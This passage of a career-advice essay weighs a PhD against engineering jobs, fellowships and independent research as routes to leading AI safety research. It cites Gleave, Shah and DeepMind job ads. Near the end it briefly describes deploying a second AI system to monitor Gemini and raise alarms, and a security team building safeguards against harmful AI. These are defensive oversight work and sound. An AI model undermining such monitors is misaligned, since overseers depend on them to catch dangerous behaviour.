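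The table also assumes that research taste will keep its value until AGI arrives. But in the small experiment by Wen and colleagues, an AI system already beat a panel of experts at predicting which ideas would work, which is the part of taste that PhDs teach best. If AI systems become reliable at this before Ines graduates in the early 2030s, judging which questions matter for safety will be the scarcer skill. She would probably learn that faster on the company's safety team than in a lab that studies image classifiers.

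## Routes without a PhD and what Shah's team now needs

The engineering job that tempted Ines is one way to become a research lead without a PhD. Other people try a mentorship programme, such as a residency or fellowship, or do research on their own. An AI-generated abstract of Shah's FAQ lists these as the other ways to learn a lead's skills, and describes moves from contributor to lead as fairly uncommon.

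Adam Gleave doesn't think a PhD is the best preparation for most jobs in AI safety. But in his March 2024 post, *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, he argues that future leads will usually learn much less from engineering jobs or independent research than from a PhD. Gleave runs FAR.AI, an AI safety research institute, so he also sees the question as an employer.

### Research engineer

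Engineers can often start without a research record. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for contributor jobs right away, even without a machine learning background. Once hired, they usually get frequent feedback from a manager and colleagues, mostly on their code and experiments. Gleave and colleagues say that engineers on a great team learn to carry out research faster than PhD students.

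Gleave objects that engineers rarely get to practise choosing what to research. Companies often set their agendas from the top, so a manager probably won't give an engineer time to explore their own ideas. Nonprofits such as Redwood, Apollo, METR and ARC often have fixed agendas too, and he thinks their staff may be too junior to mentor well. Like Shah, he says most leads at the companies seem to have PhDs.

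Anyone who takes this route in order to lead should therefore ask how much of each week they could spend on their own ideas. Half a day a week adds up to about 1,000 hours over five years.

A commenter on Gleave's essay offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities. The commenter thought five years as a research engineer was "comparably good for gaining research skills" to most PhDs, and probably somewhat better, but had a vague sense that DeepMind was an exception, where engineers learned less about research than those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

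This was only an impression, and the reader was comparing the job with most PhDs, while Gleave recommends the top programmes. Gleave also accepts that some engineering teams would be better than a PhD. He thinks the best option on one route usually beats the typical option on another, so a machine learning engineer at a top safety nonprofit is probably better off than a student at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. So the two disagree mainly about how many engineering jobs are that good.

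Gleave thinks a year or two of engineering before a PhD can be a good start for a future lead, who might then begin the PhD with more independence. He advises choosing a job that allows publishing and leads to a strong recommendation letter. Like an engineer, a research assistant in a university lab usually works on other people's ideas, but the projects tend to be publishable and professors are well placed to write a strong letter. He also suggests living on a strict budget, because moving from a company salary to a student's stipend is a large pay cut.

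### Residencies and mentored fellowships

A residency is a fixed-term job for someone who is still learning to do research. A mentored fellowship, such as MATS or Astra, pairs newcomers with an experienced researcher, usually for a few months. Both are selective, so applicants without any research or engineering work to show may struggle to get in.

Gleave says little about these programmes in his essay. He argues that few people have both the ability and the time to teach research taste. One reader called this "pretty false", arguing that MATS, Astra and AI Safety Camp attract plenty of mentors as well as newcomers, and that many researchers would happily give half an hour a week. Another replied that these mentorships are often weekly but short, and that good taste probably takes years to develop.

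The second reader has the better argument about training. A fellow who met with a mentor every week for three months would have about 13 conversations, compared with up to 250 in a five-year PhD. They would probably have time for only one project, and if the mentor proposed it, they would get little practice at choosing projects. The fellowship might also end before anyone knew whether the idea was good.

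The first reader suspected that many mentors would gladly continue mentoring after the programme ended, but had no figures. Weekly meetings for another two years would add about 100 conversations and make a fellowship a much more serious alternative to a PhD.

One advantage of a fellowship over an ordinary PhD is that the mentors work on AI safety, so they can tell a newcomer whether a result would matter. Gleave thinks most PhDs teach that judgment badly. A fellowship also lets someone like Ines find out whether she enjoys research before she commits five years to a PhD.

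### Independent research

Independent researchers don't need anyone to admit them, but they need savings or a grant. They can spend as much time as they like choosing what to study, and Gleave concedes that they avoid the bad incentives of both companies and universities.

By default, though, they work alone and without a mentor, so feedback comes slowly. Gleave thinks people who expect isolation not to affect them are probably fooling themselves. He points out that people advise even entrepreneurs, who tend to be unusually self-motivated, to find a co-founder.

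Shah suggests that people considering independent research ask whether they already have most of the skills for the project, whether they have a research record, and whether they have done well before with little accountability. He also suggests they ask who will give them feedback and how much time those people can spare. Someone with good answers to all these questions is already well on the way to being a research lead, so independent research seems to suit people who need the least training.

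Another reader of Gleave's essay, who had no undergraduate degree, described learning machine learning alone, publishing papers without much mentorship and then joining OpenAI. The reader's background was mostly in engineering, but the job left substantial time to explore research directions. A manager mentored the reader directly, and the reader also asked many other researchers for advice. The reader warned that this case was unusual.

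### Getting hired at DeepMind

Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, recommended a machine learning PhD because DeepMind's safety team was particularly short of people with PhDs (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). Even so, he said the team wanted people with a PhD "or equivalent experience".

Shah later defended DeepMind on the Effective Altruism Forum, after someone wrote that it had a reputation for caring about credentials. He said its interviews tested skills, not credentials. As far as he could tell, it would be happy to hire self-taught engineers as research engineers, though probably not as research scientists.

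But not everyone got an interview, and Shah accepted that DeepMind might be rejecting self-taught applicants before they could show what they knew. He said his own recommendation could get someone past that stage, as could good public work. When he was choosing interns for CHAI, a blog post by Matthew Rahtz was easily enough to justify an interview and almost enough to justify an offer. Shah thought it would have earned an interview at DeepMind too.

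Elizabeth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind, replied that she knew research engineers there who had found it hard to lead projects because of their job title. Shah asked for details and said he could name two engineers who were leading safety projects at the time. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that DeepMind could allow engineers to lead and still restrict them more than other companies did. Shah thought scientists led projects more often than engineers mainly because they had more experience, and that a company with a single job title would end up with much the same people in charge of projects.

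In their 2022 recruitment post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, Shah and Irving were open to scientists without PhDs who had comparable research skill, but didn't expect to see any in practice. The test for engineers that Rogers-Smith quoted, reproducing a paper in a few hundred hours, comes from this post. Three hundred hours is less than eight weeks of full-time work, so the test is a quick way for someone to find out whether they might suit the job.

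Engineers on the Alignment Team could also learn to judge whether research matters, a skill many PhD students don't learn. They could practice this directly, because anyone proposing a project there had to explain how it would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe).

A year later, Shah was still recommending the FAQ. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he answered a listener who asked whether a PhD was worth less now that private companies had almost all the best AI models. Shah said that in one way PhDs had become much better, because it was now far more feasible to do one on safety, whereas CHAI had previously been basically the only place to do that.

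Shah had some sympathy for trying to join a big company instead, depending on the research. Access to the largest models helps a lot when researchers want to use one AI system to oversee or attack another. He thought it mattered less for interpretability or for red-teaming small language models, and he liked those kinds of work about as much.

### DeepMind's requirements in 2026

DeepMind still doesn't require its safety engineers to have a PhD. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), an advertisement for a job in London on the team Shah leads, listed a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience as the minimum. Applicants also needed experience working with research teams and three years' experience in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research.

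Taken literally, the three-year minimum rules out new graduates like Ines, and anyone whose only evidence of skill is a paper they reproduced in two months. Research counts towards the three years, so a PhD student might qualify partway through the degree. In August 2026 Google advertised the same job in the United States for $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus equity. The bottom of that range is $129,000 a year more than the stipend in Ines's PhD offer.

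DeepMind's research scientist posts still ask for a PhD or an alternative, usually worded as "or equivalent practical experience", which is how Shah had described the rule on the forum. DeepMind (2026) used this wording in June for a senior staff scientist working on the safety of Gemini, its main AI model, and also asked for six years' experience and at least one publication. DeepMind (2026) used it again that month for a social scientist to study life after AGI. The same wording appeared in a post for a less senior Gemini safety scientist with significant experience of post-training, the stage that shapes a language model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text.

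Google's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) uses the same wording for a job in Toronto that also required two years of leading a research agenda. One job board labels this post "Degree Required: PhD", so people without a PhD may want to read the full requirements before ruling themselves out.

The alternative may help few people in practice, because someone without a PhD has to find another way to publish papers or lead an agenda, and most engineering jobs offer little chance to do either. The advertisements don't show how many scientists DeepMind has hired without a PhD, and none of these four scientist jobs was on Shah's own team.

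### From research to implementation

Wiblin interviewed Shah again on 4 December 2025, and 80,000 Hours published the interview in June 2026. Shah said that over the previous year or two, his team had come to need more people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it", meaning get it working in the product, and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. The team had plenty of ideas, but putting them into practice was harder because there was so much to check. This is why its hiring shifted towards software engineering.

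Suppose the team wants a second AI system to monitor Gemini and raise an alarm when something looks dangerous. Someone could think of this in an afternoon, but to deploy it, engineers would have to make sure that the monitor doesn't slow Gemini down too much, works in many languages and doesn't constantly raise false alarms. They might spend months on this without producing anything an academic conference would publish.

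Shah said his team still cares about research taste, conceptual ability and machine learning engineering. Testing how well a safety measure works requires building a good evaluation and not overfitting to it, that is, not adjusting the measure until it does well on that test but not in real use. An implementer therefore needs enough research taste to judge whether a good score shows that the measure works.

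Shah's team had only a couple of openings at the time, and he thought it was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic or OpenAI. One opening was for an engineer to test Gemini for dangerous capabilities and write the safety report. He also recommended an engineering job on DeepMind's security team, building safeguards in case an AI system tried to cause harm.

AI had also made recruitment harder. Shah expected to make fewer open calls because so many AI-assisted applications were arriving. The team had tried putting a trap for language models in its application form, but it also caught perhaps 5% of the human applicants. If DeepMind relies less on open calls, recommendations will probably matter more, which would favour people who already have an advisor, mentor or manager to vouch for them over those who have been working alone.

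Shah's statements make the FAQ's contributor jobs more attractive, at least at DeepMind. Someone who likes research and engineering equally now has a better reason to skip the PhD. But the statements don't show that research leads need less training. Suppose one lead can come up with a good project every month, and each project takes four engineers a year to finish. The lead would create enough work for 48 engineers, so the team would keep advertising for engineers even if choosing good projects was as hard as ever.

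Gleave wrote in 2024 that if existing approaches to AI safety were more or less enough, the most valuable work might be implementing and scaling them. Shah's team seems closer to that situation than it used to be, but a nonprofit that still lacks a promising approach may need a research lead far more than another engineer.

An employer's needs can also change during a PhD. Someone who followed Leike's advice and started one in autumn 2018 would have finished in 2023 or 2024, around the time Shah's team began looking for implementers. Ines would finish in the early 2030s, so she shouldn't choose between her two offers based mainly on whom DeepMind wanted to hire in 2025.
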